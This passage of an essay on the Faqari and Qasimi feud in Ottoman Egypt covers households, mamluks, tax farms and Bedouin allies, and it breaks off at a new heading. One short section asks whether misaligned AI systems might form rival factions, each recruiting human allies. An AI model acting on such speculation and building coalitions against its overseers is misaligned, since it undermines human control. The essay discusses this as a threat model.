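# The Faqari and Qasimi feud in Ottoman Egypt, its outside allies, and whether AI factions would take human ones

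## Ottoman Egypt and the question its feud raises

The Faqaris and the Qasimis were two factions that divided Egypt between them when it was an Ottoman province. From about the 1630s until 1730 they competed for the province's high offices and their revenues, and each side enlisted soldiers, Bedouin tribes and Ottoman governors against the other. Their leaders served the sultan in Istanbul and fought over who would hold power and collect money under him.

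### Conquest and government

From 1250 to 1517 Egypt was ruled by the Mamluk sultans, many of whom had started out as military slaves. They maintained their army by buying more slaves, chiefly from the lands around the Black Sea. In 1516 the Ottoman sultan Selim I invaded Syria and defeated the Mamluks. Early in 1517 he defeated them again outside Cairo, in a battle that lasted about an hour, according to the historian Jane Hathaway in *The politics of households in Ottoman Egypt* (1997). Selim pardoned some of the defeated soldiers and gave posts to those who professed loyalty. In Hathaway's reading, he wanted them as a counterweight to his own soldiers, who often rebelled. The Ottomans therefore balanced one armed group in Egypt against another from the start of their rule there.

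The sultan ruled Egypt through a governor, a pasha sent from Istanbul. According to Michael Winter's account of the sixteenth century in Daly's *The Cambridge History of Egypt* (1998), governors were appointed for a year at a time, and most in that period stayed two or three years. The governor commanded the troops, presided over a council that met four times a week, and sent Istanbul an annual tribute. The tribute rose from 16 million paras after the conquest to 20 million, or half a million gold coins, by the end of the century. Few governors stayed long enough to establish themselves in Egypt, where the men under them often spent a lifetime.

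The garrison numbered about ten thousand in the sixteenth century, and from 1554 it had seven regiments. The largest, the Janissaries, were infantry who guarded Cairo and the Citadel, the fortress above the city. The Azeban, a smaller infantry regiment, guarded the approaches to the Citadel and the seaports. Both had barracks in the Citadel, the Janissaries at the top and the Azeban at the bottom. By the end of the seventeenth century they were the two most powerful regiments in the province. Two small regiments, the Müteferrika and the Çavuşan, attended the governor. The other three were cavalry, and one of them, the Circassian regiment, at first took in former soldiers of the Mamluk sultans.

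The beys outranked the regimental officers. A bey could serve as treasurer, commander of the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca, governor of a district, or leader of an expedition against the Bedouin. The title came with a territory in most Ottoman provinces but not in Egypt, where a bey might draw his salary for a year or more while he waited for a post. The Ottoman government wanted no more than twelve beys in Egypt, but the budget of 1596–97 included salaries for forty-one. A reforming governor cut the number to twelve in 1609, and by the middle of the century there were forty again.

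Historians disagree about where this rank came from. Peter Holt, who worked out the political history of the factions around 1960, took the beys to be the successors of the senior commanders of the Mamluk sultans, which would make them resemble an old slave caste with a common tradition to defend. Hathaway rejects that descent and describes the beys as a new, Ottoman body of officials who lived by collecting taxes. On her account they were of mixed origins, and a particular patron held each group together. The evidence on their origins favours Hathaway. Winter finds no mamluks among the full beys of the sixteenth century, only among a lower grade of Circassian officers, and by the early seventeenth century the chronicles show beys who were Caucasian slaves, Bosnians, Anatolians and even native Egyptians.

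### Sources of wealth

At first salaried agents collected the land tax for the treasury. By the early seventeenth century tax farms had largely replaced them. The treasury auctioned the right to collect the taxes of a village, a district or a customs house. The winning bidder paid in advance, collected what he could from the peasants or merchants, and kept the surplus. In time almost every important office worked this way, including the governor's.

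Hathaway's chapter in Daly explains why this change put beys and regimental officers in competition with each other. Under the Mamluk sultans, and in the older provinces of the Ottoman Empire, a cavalry commander lived on the revenue from land he held in return for bringing horsemen to war, while a Janissary lived on a cash salary. Neither had much claim on the other's income. In Ottoman Egypt both drew salaries, and when inflation made those salaries unreliable in the late sixteenth century, both turned to the auctions.

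Upper Egypt, the long valley south of Cairo, was the country's main granary and its greatest agricultural prize. Its governor was based at Jirja and controlled the harvest that boats carried down the Nile to Cairo. A quarrel between two beys over the governorship later helped cause the civil war of 1711.

Some of the same grain went to Arabia with Egypt's yearly pilgrimage caravan, which carried food and money to the poor of Mecca and Medina. The pilgrimage commander was in charge of the caravan. Many Egyptian villages belonged to religious endowments that supplied this grain. Regimental officers were eager for the tax farms of these villages, because merchants and officials in Arabia traded part of the grain for coffee before it reached the poor. Coffee was the most profitable trade in the province. It came from Yemen across the Red Sea to Suez, where Janissary officers held the customs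 tax farms and went into partnership with the merchants. A patron with followers in several of these posts could profit at each stage of the journey.

The regiments also had a humbler source of income. Janissaries pressed Cairo's craftsmen to pay for their "protection" and entered them on the regiment's rolls. Hathaway reports that by the eighteenth century some 14,000 residents of Cairo, between 5 and 6 percent of the population, were on a regiment's rolls. Most of them never fought, and the boundary between soldiers and townspeople was much less sharp than it was meant to be under Ottoman law.

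### Households and mamluks

A man who wanted a share of this wealth usually needed a household. A household here meant a patron and his dependants, who were slaves, hired soldiers, servants and clients, many of them unrelated to him. Governors, beys and regimental officers all kept households. An ordinary soldier whose pay came late turned to such a patron for support, and the patron needed armed men to defend his tax farms.

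The household of Hasan Agha Bilifya shows how much power one household could hold in the late seventeenth century. He commanded a cavalry regiment, his son-in-law was a bey and the province's treasurer, and his client Mustafa al-Qazdagli was a senior officer of the Janissaries. Together, the three men ran Egypt. Hasan Agha took his surname from Bilifya, a village in Upper Egypt whose grain helped to feed the holy cities.

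Mamluks, the most distinctive members of these households, were men whom a patron had bought as slaves, usually from the Caucasus. They were most often Circassian in the seventeenth century and Georgian by the late eighteenth. Dealers brought them to Egypt young, without family or local ties. Their master had them raised as Muslims and trained to ride and to use weapons, which by this time included firearms as well as the lance. He normally then freed them, but they remained in his following. He found them places in a regiment or, if they were able and the household was strong enough, had them made beys. They could then buy mamluks of their own. Mamluks of the same master also owed one another a comrade's loyalty, a relationship called *khushdash* in Arabic.

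The Qazdagli household, founded by Mustafa al-Qazdagli, shows the process over several generations. According to Daniel Crecelius's chapter in Daly, Hasan, a Janissary commander who died in 1715, left an estate of about 3.5 million paras. His mamluk Uthman left 21.5 million, and Uthman's mamluk Sulayman left 6.9 million. Sulayman's mamluk Ibrahim then dominated Egypt from 1747 until his death in 1754. Hasan also had a freeborn son, Abd al-Rahman, who had the right to lead the household but repeatedly gave way to more forceful men. Crecelius suspects that his free birth counted against him. If so, having been enslaved had become almost a qualification for power, though this was truer in the mid-eighteenth century than a century earlier.

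During the feud, mamluks served beside many men who had never been slaves of this kind. Some had come through the *devshirme*, the levy by which the Ottomans took Christian boys, mostly from the Balkans, and raised them as soldiers and officials of the sultan. One group of beys was Bosnian. The largest number came from Anatolia. The Ottomans had armed peasants with guns for their wars against the Habsburgs, and when the fighting stopped in 1606, many of these men became bandits or mercenaries. Some drifted to Egypt and joined the garrison for a regular wage. More soldiers came after the conquest of Crete in 1669 and the failed siege of Vienna in 1683. Mustafa al-Qazdagli, who founded the household that Georgian mamluks later led, seems to have been a freeborn Anatolian soldier of this sort.

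Local men joined the army too. Istanbul did not want Arabic speakers in it, but it needed troops for Yemen, where few soldiers were willing to serve, so recruiters took whomever they could find. Hathaway (2003), in *A Tale of Two Factions*, the main modern study of the feud, pictures Balkan and Anatolian mercenaries in the same household as Circassian and Georgian mamluks and Bedouin or Turcoman tribesmen. She argues that loyalty was a practical problem in such a mixed group because the recruits had little in common before they arrived, and that the two factions took hold partly because they gave these men something to belong to.

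### From the first signs to Qazdagli rule

The first signs of the two factions date from the early decades of the seventeenth century, by most accounts from the 1630s or about 1640. The Faqari leader Ridvan Bey held the pilgrimage command almost without a break from 1631 to 1656. After his death the Qasimis became dominant, and in 1660 they massacred Faqaris whom they had defeated in the countryside. Regimental officers became more powerful than the beys in the last decades of the century. In 1711 a quarrel inside the Janissary regiment grew into a civil war, which the Qasimis and their allies won after more than two months of fighting in Cairo. The Qasimis then split, and in 1730 the Faqaris nearly destroyed them. In the 1740s the Qazdagli household, which had grown up inside the Faqari faction, took over the leadership of Egypt and kept it, with interruptions, until the French invaded in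 1798.

The beginning of this timeline is much less certain than the end. Hathaway points out that the chronicles describing the two factions in detail come from the eighteenth century. Only two known seventeenth-century narratives mention them, and the central government's archives in Istanbul do not mention them until the 1720s. She takes this to mean that the factions were still forming. Alternatively, later writers may have projected the sharp division of their own day onto an earlier, looser rivalry. The struggles among the beys in the 1640s and 1650s certainly took place, but historians rely on chroniclers writing two or three generations later to assign some of the men involved to a faction.

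### The question

Beys, officers and mamluks all began as armed servants, and by the mid-seventeenth century the strongest of them could defy the governor who nominally commanded them. When a state's armed servants become powers themselves, do they fight as a class against everyone else, or do they fight each other, with outsiders on both sides? In other words, where is the dividing line, the distinction that best predicts who fights whom?

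Egypt had seen something of both before the factions appeared. In 1589 soldiers in Cairo stormed the governor's council and then turned on the Arabic-speaking population. They announced that Arabs could no longer own white mamluks and warned them not to wear Turkish clothes. During another revolt, in 1598, soldiers killed several Arabs who wore them. The soldiers were defending their privileges as soldiers, and the conflict was roughly between the armed servants and the people they lived among. In 1609, however, soldiers fought other soldiers. Men of the three cavalry regiments swore an oath to keep an illegal levy that they had been taking from the villages. The governor marched against them with the beys, the Janissaries, the Azeban and a large force of Bedouin, although Ottoman officials regarded the Bedouin as the worst threat to order in the province.

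People now ask a similar question about AI. Developers let AI systems run software, spend money and direct other AI systems, and some people fear that such systems could one day use these powers for their own purposes. An AI is misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers or users intended. Two misaligned systems can still have incompatible aims, though much of the worry about misaligned AI assumes a conflict between humanity and the machines. Such systems might form AI factions, sets of AI systems that act together for shared ends against other AI systems. Each faction might look for human allies, much as the Faqaris and the Qasimis looked for Bedouin ones, and the main division would then not be between humans and AI.

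The beys and officers of Ottoman Egypt are a fair test of this idea, since they too held power on someone else's behalf and outgrew his control. But unlike an AI faction, they were human, shared a religion with most of the people around them, and could marry into their families.

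## What a faction was and who belonged to it

A faction in Ottoman Egypt was an alliance of households. Hathaway defines the Faqaris and the Qasimis as the only two factions, opposed to each other and dividing most or all of society between them. The chronicles leave little doubt that there were two factions and that they were enemies, at least in the early eighteenth century. How much of society they divided is harder to settle because it depends on what counts as belonging to a faction.

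### Households, mamluks and the followings of sultans

A faction contained many households, each with one patron, and these patrons could be rivals. In the 1690s a bey named Ibrahim challenged Hasan Agha Bilifya and his partners, although all of them were Faqaris. A person could belong to a faction only by belonging to one of its households. Hathaway compares the two loyalties to those a voter may feel towards a candidate and the candidate's party.

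Both factions included mamluks as well as men who had never been slaves. Belonging to a faction was therefore not the same as being a mamluk, and knowing that a man was a mamluk did not tell you which side he was on.

The factions differed from the followings that formed under the Mamluk sultans before 1517, though the two are easily confused. Several of these earlier followings existed at once, each tied to one man. Each senior commander bought and trained his own mamluks, and if he became sultan, his men rose with him and took their name from his title. The mamluks of al-Zahir Baybars, who reigned from 1260 to 1277, were the Zahiris, and those of al-Mu'ayyad Shaykh, a sultan of the early fifteenth century, were the Mu'ayyadis. A new sultan usually kept his own men near him in Cairo and sent his predecessor's men to posts in the provinces, often in Syria.

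Hathaway distinguishes factions from households by the words chroniclers used for them. They called a household a "house" (*bayt* in Arabic) or a "gate" (*kapı* in Turkish). For a household based in a barracks, or for the following of a Mamluk sultan, they used words that simply mean "group", such as *ta'ifa*. They called the Faqaris and Qasimis *farqatayn*, "two sides", from an Arabic root meaning "to separate". Writers used a closely related word for Muslims and Crusaders, and in modern Arabic that word means a sports team. The vocabulary implies that people thought of the factions as a pair, each defined by the other.

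This is good evidence for the eighteenth century, when those chroniclers wrote, and weaker evidence for the seventeenth. The earliest trace of the Qasimis that she has found is in the work of Haci Ali, a Turkish chronicler of the wars in Yemen. He describes the followers of Qasim Bey, who was powerful in Egypt in the 1620s, and calls them a *taife*, the Turkish form of the ordinary word for a group. He also writes that one party customarily dominated in Egypt, but he does not mention a second party of the same kind.

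The factions also lasted much longer than a sultan's following. They were rivals for about a century, and their names still mattered after the Qasimis' defeat in 1730. In the 1760s Ali Bey al-Kabir, who led the Qazdagli household, set out to eliminate the remaining Qasimis, including some who had been firm allies of earlier Qazdagli leaders. Factions and households differed less in how long they lasted, since the Qazdagli household survived for more than a hundred years.

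The argument from reach is the most ambitious of the three. A chronicler known as al-Qinali puts "soldiers and bedouin and peasants" on the two sides, in Hathaway's translation, and she adds merchants, district governors, and the artisans of Cairo and most other towns. The claim is convincing for officials, because the factions divided the offices between them. It is much less convincing for ordinary townspeople, since Hathaway allows that those outside the army and the administration may have identified with a faction only while a procession was passing, which hardly made them parties to the feud.

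### An old pattern or a new one

Many historians have seen the feud as a continuation of the factional quarrels of the Mamluk sultanate. This view has some support, since a seventeenth-century bey built up his household much as a fifteenth-century commander had. Madiha Doss, in *Military Chronicles of 17th Century Egypt as an Aspect of Popular Culture* (1996), still traced the split to a conflict between two Mamluk households.

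This view gave historians reason to look for two founders. Holt found a powerful and long-lived Qasim Bey who might have founded the Qasimis. He could find no equally prominent man called Dhu'l-Faqar, the name from which "Faqari" derives, and guessed that admirers had given the name as an honorific to Ridvan Bey, the long-serving pilgrimage commander. Doris Behrens-Abouseif later argued that Dhu'l-Faqar Bey was also a real person.

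Hathaway objects that only the legends require two founders with matching names. She accepts that the Qasimis may have grown out of the party of Qasim Bey, but she believes the Faqaris took their name from Dhu'l-Faqar, the double-bladed sword of Ali, the Prophet Muhammad's son-in-law. The Janissaries, who had close ties with the Faqaris, revered the sword and carried its image on their banners. If she is right, the Faqaris formed around an emblem rather than a founder, and the two factions became a matching pair only gradually.

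The two interpretations also disagree about a genealogy from the 1630s that traces the descent of a Ridvan Bey from Barquq, the first Circassian sultan of Egypt, and from the Prophet's tribe. Historians have often read it as an attempt to revive the Mamluk order, and Holt attributed it to Ridvan Bey the pilgrimage commander. But the commander was a Georgian who left no sons, while the Ridvan in the genealogy is a Circassian with seven, two of them named Özbek and Khushqadam. Hathaway identifies him as Ridvan Bey Abu'l-Shawarib, a Qasimi who had sons with those names. She adds that the sultanate had been gone for more than a century and nobody expected its return. Her correction seems sound, but a Qasimi leader still thought Mamluk ancestry worth claiming, so the old regime survived at least as a source of prestige.

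She herself argues that two-sided splits are typical of decentralised empires with mixed populations, where a faction gives newcomers of many origins something to belong to and a common enemy. The Qasimis are her best example. In Istanbul, Bosnians and other men from the Balkans were often on bad terms with men from the Caucasus. When the Bosnian Ahmed Bey Bushnaq became pilgrimage commander in Egypt in 1656, the Faqaris complained that he was an outsider. Yet in the next generation his supposed nephew, Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab, led the Qasimis together with the Circassian Ivaz Bey, so the faction had joined two groups that might have been expected to fight.

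Hathaway compares Egypt with other societies that split in two. The Blues and Greens of the Roman and Byzantine empires began as the performers and supporters of chariot-racing teams. They wore their team's colours and fought in the streets, and the emperor favoured one side. In Iran the Haydaris and the Ni'matis, or Ni'matullahis, took their names from two Muslim mystics of the fifteenth century and divided the neighbourhoods of every city between them. They fought ritual battles with fists, sticks and stones, and each had an allied tribe in the countryside. By the seventeenth century people had forgotten the mystics and knew the two sides only as enemies.

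These cases make it plausible that a two-sided feud can outlive its original cause. They are weaker evidence that decentralised empires produce such feuds, because the Guelphs and Ghibellines of medieval Tuscany, another of her examples, divided a region of city-states, and in Iran a shah encouraged the rivalry.

Michel Tuchscherer, reviewing the book in 2005, accepts most of her case. He agrees that the split did not continue the Mamluk regime and was not peculiar to Egypt, and he considers her account of the two names convincing and probably definitive. But he questions how close her parallels are. One is the feud between the Qays and the Yemen, the "northern" and "southern" Arabs of Syria and Palestine. He points out that this feud was almost wholly rural and lasted many centuries, whereas Egypt's factions were mainly urban, belonged chiefly to the ruling elite and lasted little more than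 a century. He says the same of her other cases, which is less convincing because the Iranian factions persisted from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth.

Tuchscherer's sharper criticism concerns Yemen, an Ottoman province from 1538 to 1636 with a garrison drawn largely from Egypt. Hathaway suggests that the factions owed a good deal to this connection and that their Bedouin allies may have come from Yemen. She thinks one Bedouin group in the Nile Delta, the Zayidiyya, might descend from Zaydis, members of a Shi'i sect that ruled much of Yemen. Tuchscherer finds this hardly tenable. He is equally unconvinced that the Sa'd, one of the two Bedouin blocs, were in southern Arabia during the years when Egyptian sources do not mention them, since the only basis for this is that a tribe of the same name lived there. Hathaway admits that her evidence is circumstantial, and the similarity of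 names is too slight to support her argument, but her definition of the factions does not depend on it.

### Leaders, members and allies

Popular accounts often describe the two sides as mamluk factions. The men who led them had more varied origins than that.

| Leader | Faction | Origin | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridvan Bey al-Faqari | Faqari | Georgian mamluk | Pilgrimage commander, 1631–1656 |
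| Hasan Agha Bilifya | Faqari | Probably a product of the sultan's palace | Commander of a cavalry regiment |
| Mustafa al-Qazdagli | Faqari | Probably a freeborn Anatolian | Senior Janissary officer |
| Qaytas Bey | Faqari | Kurd | Bey, executed in 1715 |
| Ridvan Bey Abu'l-Shawarib | Qasimi | Circassian mamluk | Bey in the 1630s |
| Ahmed Bey Bushnaq | Qasimi | Bosnian, apparently trained in Istanbul | Pilgrimage commander from 1656 |
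| Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab | Qasimi | Bosnian | Bey, leader after 1711 |
| Ivaz Bey | Qasimi | Circassian | Bey, killed in 1711 |
| Çerkes Mehmed Bey | Qasimi | Circassian mamluk | Bey, leader in the 1720s |

Three of these nine were certainly mamluks, and Ivaz Bey very likely was. Two held their power as regimental officers. Sons could also inherit a following. Özbek Bey took over his father Abu'l-Shawarib's household, and Ivaz's son Ismail Bey became one of the last great Qasimi leaders. It is safer to call the factions household-led. Mamluks were prominent in both and became more so over time, but a man did not need to have been a slave to lead either one.

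Lower down the social scale, membership depended on ties to a household. A mercenary in a bey's pay was a member, and so was an artisan whose place on a regiment's rolls made him the client of one of its officers. Other artisans were at most sympathisers. The Bedouin tribes were closer to allies than members. They had their own chiefs and quarrels, some were in Egypt long before the factions, and a few joined neither side. The chroniclers blur this distinction. Ahmed al-Damurdashi, for example, gives two Cairo grandees the titles of tribal chiefs, calling Hasan Agha Bilifya shaykh of the Sa'd and Ivaz Bey shaykh of the Haram, the Bedouin blocs on their respective sides.

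Hathaway and Doss translate the opening of al-Qinali's chronicle differently, which affects where the line between the factions lay. In Hathaway's translation, both sides include soldiers, Bedouin and peasants. Doss translates the phrase as "militaries and civilians", and her version includes a remark, absent from Hathaway's, that the two were divided among themselves "but against the Arabs united". "Arabs" in these chronicles usually means the Bedouin. On that reading, the factions were rivals within a soldiery that united against the tribes.

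The stories that follow do not support this as a general rule, because, as Doss herself notes, tribes in them side with one faction or the other. The Arabic is also hard to translate. A few words later, one translator writes that the Faqaris love protégés and the other that they enjoy music. The remark may show that contemporaries could imagine a common front against outsiders, but it is too uncertain to support further conclusions.

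### Colours, standards and processions

The Faqaris' colour was white and the Qasimis' red. Al-Jabarti, a historian born in 1754 who edited the older chronicles, claims that members used their faction's colour for their clothes, their dishes and even their food. Hathaway treats the claim about food as a tall tale. White and red were also the colours of the Yemen and the Qays, so the factions seem to have borrowed from an older, famous rivalry. Both were Ottoman colours too, and Selim I apparently carried banners of each colour into Egypt.

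People told the factions apart by their lances. The Faqaris' had a knob at the tip, which the chroniclers call a pomegranate, and the Qasimis' had a flat metal plate. Hathaway argues that the knob was the top of a *tuğ*, the horsetail standard of Ottoman commanders, and that the plate was the standard of the Mamluk sultans. The French traveller Jean de Thévenot offers some contemporary support, reporting that in September 1658 the Faqari governor of Upper Egypt entered Cairo with more than three thousand men and a horsetail on a pike. By the eighteenth century, at least, the emblems had become badges, and no chronicler gives them a political meaning, so it would be wrong to infer that the Faqaris stood for the Ottomans and the Qasimis for the old regime.

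The factions displayed their badges in two great processions, one that escorted a new governor into Cairo and one that saw off the pilgrims to Mecca. The Faqaris and the Qasimis marched together in both, honouring the sultan's representative or a pilgrimage the sultan sponsored, whereas rival factions in Iran held competing processions. The Cairo factions could be enemies and still share a public duty, which fits a contest over who would hold office under the sultan.

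### Stories of origin

Three stories explained how the feud began. The first is little more than a list of pairs of famous enemies, which the chroniclers recite to show that Egypt had always had two sides. Many of the names come from popular epics, such as that of the Banu Hilal, an Arab tribe that migrated across North Africa. Another pair refers to Husayn, the Prophet's grandson, and the caliph Yazid, whose army killed him in 680. Al-Damurdashi gives Husayn's party the white flag and Yazid's the red. Because the list sets heroes against villains, this makes villains of the Qasimis, although he wrote of some of their leaders with great respect.

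In the second story, Selim I has just conquered Cairo and visits an aged Mamluk commander named Sudun, who has chained up his two sons to keep them out of the war. Selim frees the brothers, Qasim and Dhu'l-Faqar, and has them joust before him. The contest turns into a real fight, and the factions descend from the two teams. In the chronicler Ahmed Çelebi's version, the Ottoman soldiers side with Qasim and the Egyptians with Dhu'l-Faqar. Al-Jabarti reverses the sides, so the story cannot establish which faction, if either, was the "Ottoman" one. Ahmed Çelebi's version also cannot be true as told, because the Sudun he names was fatally wounded in Syria in 1516, before Selim reached Cairo.

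In the third story, Qasim Bey, the treasurer, entertains Dhu'l-Faqar Bey, the pilgrimage commander, in a splendid new hall. Dhu'l-Faqar invites him back and fills his own house with beys and officers, all of them his mamluks. He tells Qasim that these men will pray for him after he dies, and asks whether the hall will do the same. The chroniclers set the story in the reign of Selim I, but beys began to monopolise those two offices only around 1600. Hathaway dates the finished version to about 1730, when the Faqaris had outlasted their rivals, so the moral was easy to draw.

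Hathaway argues that such tales, told in barracks and coffeehouses, gave a recruit from Georgia or Bosnia a reason to hate the other faction when he had none of his own. As a parallel, she cites Konstantin Mihalowicz, a Serb who served with the Janissaries in the fifteenth century. He recorded a legend in which Ali throws his sword into the sea and the water seethes for three days, much as in the tales of King Arthur. His memoir shows that recruits retold Islamic lore in forms familiar from home, but Hathaway has no direct account of what a new Faqari was told in Cairo two centuries later. The tales probably did have the effect she describes, but she infers it from the tales themselves.

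### How far to trust the chronicles

The detailed chronicles all date from the eighteenth century, so much depends on the two earlier narratives that mention the factions, and these are of little use on the beys. In his satire on peasants, Yusuf al-Shirbini describes the Sa'd and the Haram as brutes who oppress and feud in the countryside. Evliya Çelebi, in his travel book, pairs the Haram with a different enemy. The chronicler al-Hallaq recounts the clash around 1640 that later writers took for the first between the factions, but he does not name the factions. Al-Jabarti dates their appearance to 1640 and adds that God alone knows the truth.

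The fullest accounts are in the Damurdashi chronicles, a set of related texts whose name refers to an order of Muslim mystics founded in Egypt by Muhammad Demirdash. Their authors had ties to the Azeban regiment, which was allied with the Qasimis in 1711. Doss argues that the chronicles began as oral performances and that the manuscripts preserve different tellings of one narrative. In one copy, the author is called "the panegyrist", which suggests a professional reciter. Doss dates the group to the second half of the seventeenth century, which would make it nearly contemporary with much of the feud. Hathaway places the main texts between the 1730s and about 1755. Hathaway's later dates fit the finished works better, since al-Damurdashi recounts fighting in the 1720s, but the works may well draw on older recitations.

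Doss's comparison of two copies shows how factional motives could enter a story. Both describe an attack on the pilgrims in the early 1690s. In both, beys had attacked Bedouin who were supposed to carry grain to the holy cities, and the Bedouin took revenge on the caravan. Only one copy mentions a rumour that the Faqaris had plotted the attack because rivals held the treasury and the pilgrimage command, and it rejects the rumour. People evidently used the feud to explain events even when a simpler quarrel over camels and plunder was explanation enough.

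Abdurrahman Bey, a governor of Upper Egypt in the early eighteenth century, is Hathaway's clearest evidence that no one could stay neutral between the factions. He called himself a Faqari at some times and a Qasimi at others, and he was assassinated because he would not stay loyal to either. He made both claims while governing the richest district in Egypt, so birth, religion and language cannot have fixed a man's faction.

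Ismail al-Khashshab, a poet who wrote a history of Egypt for the French occupiers around 1800, relied on what his father and other scholars had told him, and he mistakenly described Çerkes Mehmed Bey as a Faqari. Çerkes Mehmed was a Qasimi, and so was his great enemy, Ismail Bey, the son of Ivaz. Hathaway supposes al-Khashshab assumed that the enemy of a Qasimi must have been a Faqari. If so, less than a century after the event, an educated man could no longer imagine a faction at war with itself. The chroniclers of the 1730s wrote about as long after the struggles of the 1640s, and they may have sorted those earlier beys into Faqaris and Qasimis in the same way.

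## Bedouin tribes as allies

Most of Egypt's taxes came from the land, and in much of the countryside a tribe had more armed men than any official. A bey in Cairo needed tribesmen to fight for him and help collect his revenue, while their chief needed an ally in Cairo, where the treasury sold tax farms and the governor decided who went to prison. The two Bedouin blocs, the Sa'd and the Haram, joined the feud between the Faqaris and the Qasimis largely through such bargains.

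The name "Bedouin" can mislead, so here it means any member of a tribe, whatever he did for a living. In *The Rise of Provincial Arab Ruling Families in Mamluk Egypt, 1350–1517*, Rapoport (2022) writes that fifteenth-century writers mostly called these people "Arabs" and hardly ever used the Arabic word for desert nomads. Muslim villagers in Egypt commonly identified themselves with an Arab or Berber clan, and he argues that the great rural families came from the armed men of such villages and from peasants who had lost their land. He is describing the period before the Ottoman conquest, but the description also fits some of the tribes in the feud, while others moved about with their animals.

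### How a tax farm joined a bey to a tribe

According to Hathaway, a bey paid for his tax farm before he collected anything from it. He lived in Cairo or another large town, so he sent agents to gather the taxes and look after the land. The agents could do little against the local tribe's will, so they had to befriend it or subdue it by force. A bey who had already spent his money had good reason to prefer friendship. His tribal partners then became the strongest power in the district. Sometimes their chief ran the tax farm for the bey, which gave the tribe a hold over the revenue as well as the land.

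By then the tribe had almost as much to lose as the bey. A rival who claimed the tax farm needed his own tribesmen to work it, usually from the other bloc, and they could take over only by pushing out the tribe already there. A dispute between two men in Cairo over a tax farm could therefore set whole tribes fighting.

The Ottoman government had once tried to manage without tribal chiefs, an attempt that Winter (1992) traces through the sultan's orders to Egypt in *Egyptian Society Under Ottoman Rule, 1517–1798*. In the sixteenth century Arab chiefs governed many rural districts and farmed their taxes, but were constantly in debt to the treasury. In 1575 the sultan decided to replace them with beys in every province except Buhayra, on the western border. The first of these beys, Süleyman Bey, began well in Upper Egypt. He obtained a rotating force of a thousand soldiers and money for a fort,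 and in October 1576 the sultan congratulated the governor on the results.

Then the tribes revolted. Süleyman put the revolt down and beheaded more than 150 men, but the district's revenue fell sharply, and by 1579 he owed the treasury money. He blamed fields that the Nile flood had not reached, the same excuse the chiefs had always given. The sultan told the governor to choose one of two exiled members of the family that had ruled Upper Egypt before Süleyman, and that family kept the district until 1610. Beys then governed it for about fifty years, but they too relied on the chiefs, who shipped grain to their friends in the capital and supplied them with horsemen.

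Chiefs needed protectors just as badly. The government often imprisoned them for debt or exiled them to Rhodes, and special armed units seized their property. Mansur ibn Baghdad, who held the Delta district of Minufiyya, lost his office in 1572 and spent two years in prison before a new governor released him and gave him the district back. He had influential friends in Istanbul. Eighteenth-century chiefs looked for such friends among the beys and officers of Cairo, who by then had more to offer.

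Much of the harm fell on the peasants. Two villagers from Minufiyya travelled to Istanbul to accuse Mansur and another chief of killing men, abducting women and boys, and stealing camels. The chiefs also took two purses a year on top of the three or four that were due (officials counted large sums in purses). The villagers offered to pay the treasury directly, and add a purse, if the sultan would protect them from the chiefs. Winter found no record of his answer. Al-Qinali put peasants on both sides of the feud, but villagers like these would have joined any alliance unwillingly.

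The bargain predated Ottoman rule. In 1350 a chief known as al-Ahdab, "the hunchback", led a rising around Asyut in Upper Egypt. Officers who could not collect taxes from their assigned villages would ask him for a note to the peasants, and he would make sure they were paid. An army from Cairo defeated the rising after about five years, but the sultanate then made al-Ahdab, who had shown that he could deliver taxes, responsible for them and for order in part of the region. According to Rapoport, the government had backed another tribe, the Banu Hilal, against him, and his men had beaten it repeatedly. During the final campaign the commander from Cairo summoned four hundred of the Banu Hilal's horsemen as if he wanted their help, then executed them and took their horses and weapons.

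### Where each bloc held land

The blocs' holdings made a patchwork, concentrated in the Nile Delta, and they changed over time. This is roughly how they stood:

| District | Position | Who was strong there |
|---|---|---|
| Buhayra | Western Delta | Haram, by the early eighteenth century |
| Mansura | Eastern Delta | Haram, in the 1720s |
| Sharqiyya | Eastern Delta | Haram at the Ottoman conquest; a Sa'd clan by about 1740 |
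| Minufiyya | Central Delta | Haram present in the late seventeenth century |
| Qalyubiyya | Just north of Cairo | Sa'd |
| Giza | Just west of Cairo | Contested in the 1720s |
| Al-Bahnasa | Upper Egypt | Probably Sa'd |
| Jirja | Upper Egypt | The Hawwara, who belonged to neither bloc |

The Sa'd held the northern approach to Cairo, and the Haram held much of the Delta beyond it. A Faqari bey with allies in Qalyubiyya could therefore hope to control river traffic between Cairo and the sea.

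The entry for al-Bahnasa rests on Hathaway's inference that the Sa'd must have been the leading tribe, because Hasan Agha Bilifya, whom al-Damurdashi calls "shaykh of the Sa'd", held a cluster of village tax farms there. Her reasoning follows from how tax farms worked, but she cites no chronicler who places the Sa'd in al-Bahnasa. At the end of the seventeenth century, the Banu Wafi, a North African tribe with no lasting tie to either bloc, were causing havoc in the district.

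Al-Damurdashi also overstated the Haram's hold on Buhayra. He claimed that all the Bedouin there belonged to the bloc, but a mid-seventeenth-century North African traveller cited by Winter found three tribes from farther west settled in the province. The traveller also reported that the rulers in Cairo played one tribe off against another.

### The Zayidiyya

The Zayidiyya, a tribe of the Haram bloc, lived around the town of Wasim in the Giza district. In 1712, the year after the civil war, the Faqari leader Qaytas Bey sent Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab to Giza as a trick. Qaytas meant to return secretly to Cairo and drive out the other Qasimi leaders while Abu Shanab was away. Before setting out, Abu Shanab enlisted the Zayidiyya.

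About fifteen years later the tribe was still serving the same household. Abu Shanab had died, and his mamluk Çerkes Mehmed Bey was fighting the Faqari leader Dhu'l-Faqar Bey for control of the province. The Zayidiyya took Çerkes Mehmed's side and tried to seize Giza, just outside Cairo, from a district governor who supported Dhu'l-Faqar. Hathaway thinks the tribe was also trying to add Giza to the Haram's territory.

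Dhu'l-Faqar obtained an order from the Ottoman governor to kill every man, woman, and child over five in the Zayidiyya tribe. He then attacked the tribe in Giza with artillery. The Zayidiyya left their embroidered cloth and old women with local peasants and rode off with the other women and the children to join Çerkes Mehmed in Jirja, far up the Nile.

The Zayidiyya must have been on tolerable terms with at least some of the villagers around them, since a tribe would hardly leave its old women with people it had only robbed. They had also stayed loyal to one household for fifteen years, through a change of leader, even though their patrons' opponents had the governor on their side. Al-Damurdashi tells both stories without explaining what Abu Shanab or Çerkes Mehmed gave the tribe in return. The risk to the tribe is clearer, because a governor had condemned nearly all its people for a war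 fought mainly over power in Cairo.

### The Habayiba of Dijwa

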